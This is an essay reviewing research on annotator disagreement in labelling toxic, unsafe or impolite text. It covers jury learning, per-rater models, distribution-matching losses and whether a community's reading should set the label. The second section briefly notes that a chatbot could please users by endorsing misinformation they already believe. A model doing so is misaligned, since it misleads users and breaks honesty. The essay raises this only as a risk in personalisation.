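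### Deferring to those affected, to users or to experts

A developer could instead ask only the group that a text targets to label it. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for this. Members of that group suffer the harm if the text is harmful, and they usually have the most relevant experience. The rule is harder to apply when a text sets two groups against each other, for example by claiming that members of one group hurt members of another. The rule also gives people from targeted groups the unpleasant job of reading hostile posts about themselves.

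Letting users decide suits private conversations, because someone who wants formal replies can have them without imposing formality on anyone else. Asking for a preference is better than inferring it from the user's group, because groups overlap so much. But personal settings can't determine whether a forum should remove a comment for everyone. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues add that a chatbot could satisfy a user by supporting misinformation they already believe, so someone still has to decide when personalisation is appropriate.

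People can at least object to a published definition. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes the categories OpenAI used to detect undesired content. It acknowledges that much of the data came from a US-centric context and that the researchers designed the categories to fit those data. Publishing the categories makes such a bias easier to find but doesn't remove it.

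Definitions can also differ from what people mean by a word. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who tried to get high agreement on which television programmes were violent. Their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of home-video mishaps, in the same class as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Experts can handle cases that a definition doesn't cover. In *STAR* (2024), a project that tested whether chatbots would break rules, arbitrators considered the reasons given by raters who disagreed, then wrote their own. One dispute was whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke a rule. Others can challenge these written reasons, which a vote count doesn't provide. But an arbitrator's background can influence a decision as much as a rater's can. Expertise matters more for some labels than for others. A developer should ask doctors whether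 medical advice is dangerous, but doctors have no special authority on whether an email is polite.

### Predicting each rater's answer

Most of these rules require ratings from every relevant group for every item, which is expensive. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict the missing ratings.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a network with one output per rater. The shared part learns from everyone's labels, and each output learns from one rater's labels. The model then takes a majority vote among its predictions. On 27,665 posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, it predicted the majority label slightly better than an ordinary classifier, with an F1 score of 0.595 against 0.573. It did better on only two of six emotion labels from a group of 82 raters. Many of those raters had labelled too few texts for the model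 to learn how they label.

The predicted votes are more useful for showing where people would disagree. In the hate speech data, their average variance was 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got the label right, out of a maximum of 0.25. A platform could send the divided cases to human moderators, and could also change how it combines the predicted votes without retraining the model. But the predictions can't include the views of groups that weren't recruited as annotators.

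*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgments count by specifying the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The model draws 100 such juries from the raters in its dataset and predicts how toxic each juror would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. It averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.90 points on average. The average error was 0.81 for a version of the jury model that used only the raters' groups, and 0.61 for the full model, which also included individual raters' habits. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling individuals, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' later experiments.

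Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of those juries. They had 2.9 times the share of non-White members among the dataset's raters, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments. The researchers attribute the differences in verdicts to the juries' diversity. However, the jury model also predicted the average rating of ordinary ten-person panels better than the classifier did (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), so some verdicts may have changed because the model was more accurate. Running the jury model with the dataset's own mix of raters would show how many changes came from the moderators' choices.

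Fleisig, Abebe and Klein automated the choice of jury. One model predicts which group a text targets, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it, using their demographics and their answers to a short survey about their online experiences. The average error in predicting the target group's mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Each text had only five raters, so the target group's mean often comes from one or two people.

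The first model's guess at least partly matched the correct target group in 81 of 100 texts checked. For the other 19, the system would have consulted the wrong people. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein recommend using their predictions to find texts that need more ratings from a community, not to replace those ratings.

### Predicting the whole split

Other models skip the verdict and predict what share of people would give each answer. As Xu and Jurgens explain, these models typically learn to match both individual ratings and the overall split. A common penalty for getting the split wrong is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p(y) is the actual share of answer y and q(y) is the predicted share:

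D = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

If 42% of raters call a reply unsafe, a prediction of 42% has a penalty of 0 and a prediction of 10% has a penalty of 0.35.

A model can predict the overall split of labels correctly while making large errors about particular groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that predicts the reverse still gets the overall rate of 50% right. Even when the predicted split is accurate for every group, someone has to decide what to do with a reply that 42% of people would call unsafe.

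Newer models build group structure into the network. The one in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) sends each prediction through specialised parts, chosen partly by the rater's demographics. For every demographic group in a large toxicity dataset, this model made smaller errors than jury learning and the other models tested. On POPQUORN's politeness ratings, it only tied with the best models for gender and education, and on DICES a tuned version of Llama did best. Between 85% and 92% of the raters in those two datasets and in POPQUORN's offensiveness data appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model could partly rely on recognising individuals. The overlap was only 40% in the toxicity data, which makes the model's success there more convincing.

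*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, without using demographics, and reports better results than either majority voting or a separate model for each rater. Grouping raters this way avoids assuming that age or race explains their views. But a cluster of like-minded raters may not correspond to any community, which makes it hard to justify giving the cluster a particular weight. Ali and colleagues found that keeping disagreement in the training data can also affect a chatbot's behaviour.

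Small groups remain a problem because researchers need to collect enough ratings from them. Mehrotra and colleagues combined language models' ratings with a limited number of human ones, and collected more of the human ratings from groups that the models seemed to predict badly. Compared with choosing raters at random, this reduced the error on politeness for raters aged 50 and over from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, but raised the average error across three age groups from 6.4 to 7.1 points. The budget was fixed, so collecting more ratings from one group left fewer for the others.

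### Replacing one word with several

Splitting a label, as Pluralis did with safety and cultural appropriateness, can avoid part of the problem. If raters labelled deference and friendliness separately, the invented Groups A and B would give identical labels. A developer could then build a steering vector for each quality and let users choose the mix. A user from Group A might choose equal amounts of both, while a user from Group B might choose only deference.

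Separate labels can also show that no choice is necessary. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe one rater who wants a reply without discrimination and another who wants a concise one. The two raters may choose different replies from a given pair, but a third reply could satisfy both. Similarly, Groups A, B and C all consider a text polite if it is both deferential and friendly. Such a text would not satisfy a group that finds friendliness rude.

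Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divided "unsafe" into 483 concepts, such as ammunition. A program marks about ten of these as present in a typical text. One type of model they tested estimates how much weight each rater gives each concept, using only that rater's past labels. The researchers applied their method to the DICES dataset and found that demographic groups prioritised different safety concerns.

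The method treats every difference between raters as a difference in how they weigh or combine concepts. The same program detects the concepts for everyone, so a rater who misreads slang will appear to have unusual priorities. The weights also can't be negative, so the model can't represent a rater who considers a reply safer because it includes a warning.

Narrower questions don't always produce more agreement. Chance and colleagues' raters agreed somewhat better on whether a slur was derogatory (alphas of 0.19 to 0.33) than on whether to report a post by a community member (0.17 to 0.20). But alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.22 for the context in which the writer used the slur. Many posts didn't give raters enough information to answer.

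A judgment derived from several narrow labels can also differ from the one people would make themselves. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to conclude that an outfit broke a dress code than to report that it had the features the code prohibited. A system that derives "unsafe" from a checklist may therefore apply that label more often than the raters who filled in the checklist would. If McDowell is right about thick terms, any such checklist will also fail on some new cases.

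### Whether a group's reading has authority

Choosing a rule gives some people more control over a label than others, and there are serious arguments about what could justify that.

One argument is that a community's reading has authority because its members know the language and live with the consequences. If speakers of African American English find "I saw his ass yesterday" harmless, outsiders who find it offensive have misunderstood the sentence, however many of them there are. Outsiders who do understand a post still have no obvious right to decide how much abuse its targets should tolerate. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues distinguish bias in the statistical sense, where a rater's answers are far from the average, from bias in the sense of prejudice, which may have produced the average itself.

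The opposing argument is that belonging to a group can't make a reading correct. People with racist beliefs also tend to agree that certain anti-Black posts are inoffensive, and few researchers would let them set the target. To exclude them, a developer needs a standard other than agreement within a group. Members of a community can also misunderstand a text. Chance and colleagues describe two raters from the same community who disagreed about a tweet that mentioned "a lemonade moment". The first took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and the second thought it was nonsense. If the tweet did refer to Beyoncé, the second rater lacked the knowledge needed to understand it.

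Each of these arguments suits a different kind of disagreement. When raters interpret a text differently, the developer should look for people who know the dialect or the reference, and group membership is only a rough guide to who does. Even relativists can accept that some raters misunderstand the words. When raters understand a text equally well but weigh its features differently or set different thresholds for a label, knowledge can't settle the disagreement, and the people who bear the consequences have a much stronger claim to set the target.

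That claim does not resolve the problem of members who disagree with their own group. Across all their questions, Chance and colleagues found low agreement for the three slurs (alphas of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21), although every rater belonged to the relevant community. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, and the samples were tiny. But large minorities also appear elsewhere. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 30% of Black raters did not call the reply unsafe. If a developer adopts the majority view of Black raters, the label will appear to represent the views of this outvoted minority too.

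Defenders of group voting can answer that every vote has losers and that the result doesn't imply unanimity. A majority vote of all raters would also overrule many Black raters, and would hide that most of them objected. Publishing each group's split alongside the label would show that the group is divided, although the dissenters would still be outvoted.

Gordon and colleagues try to avoid treating groups as uniform by predicting each juror's response individually and showing how much members of each group disagree. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. The platform chooses who sits on the jury and what happens after the verdict, so it remains responsible for both.
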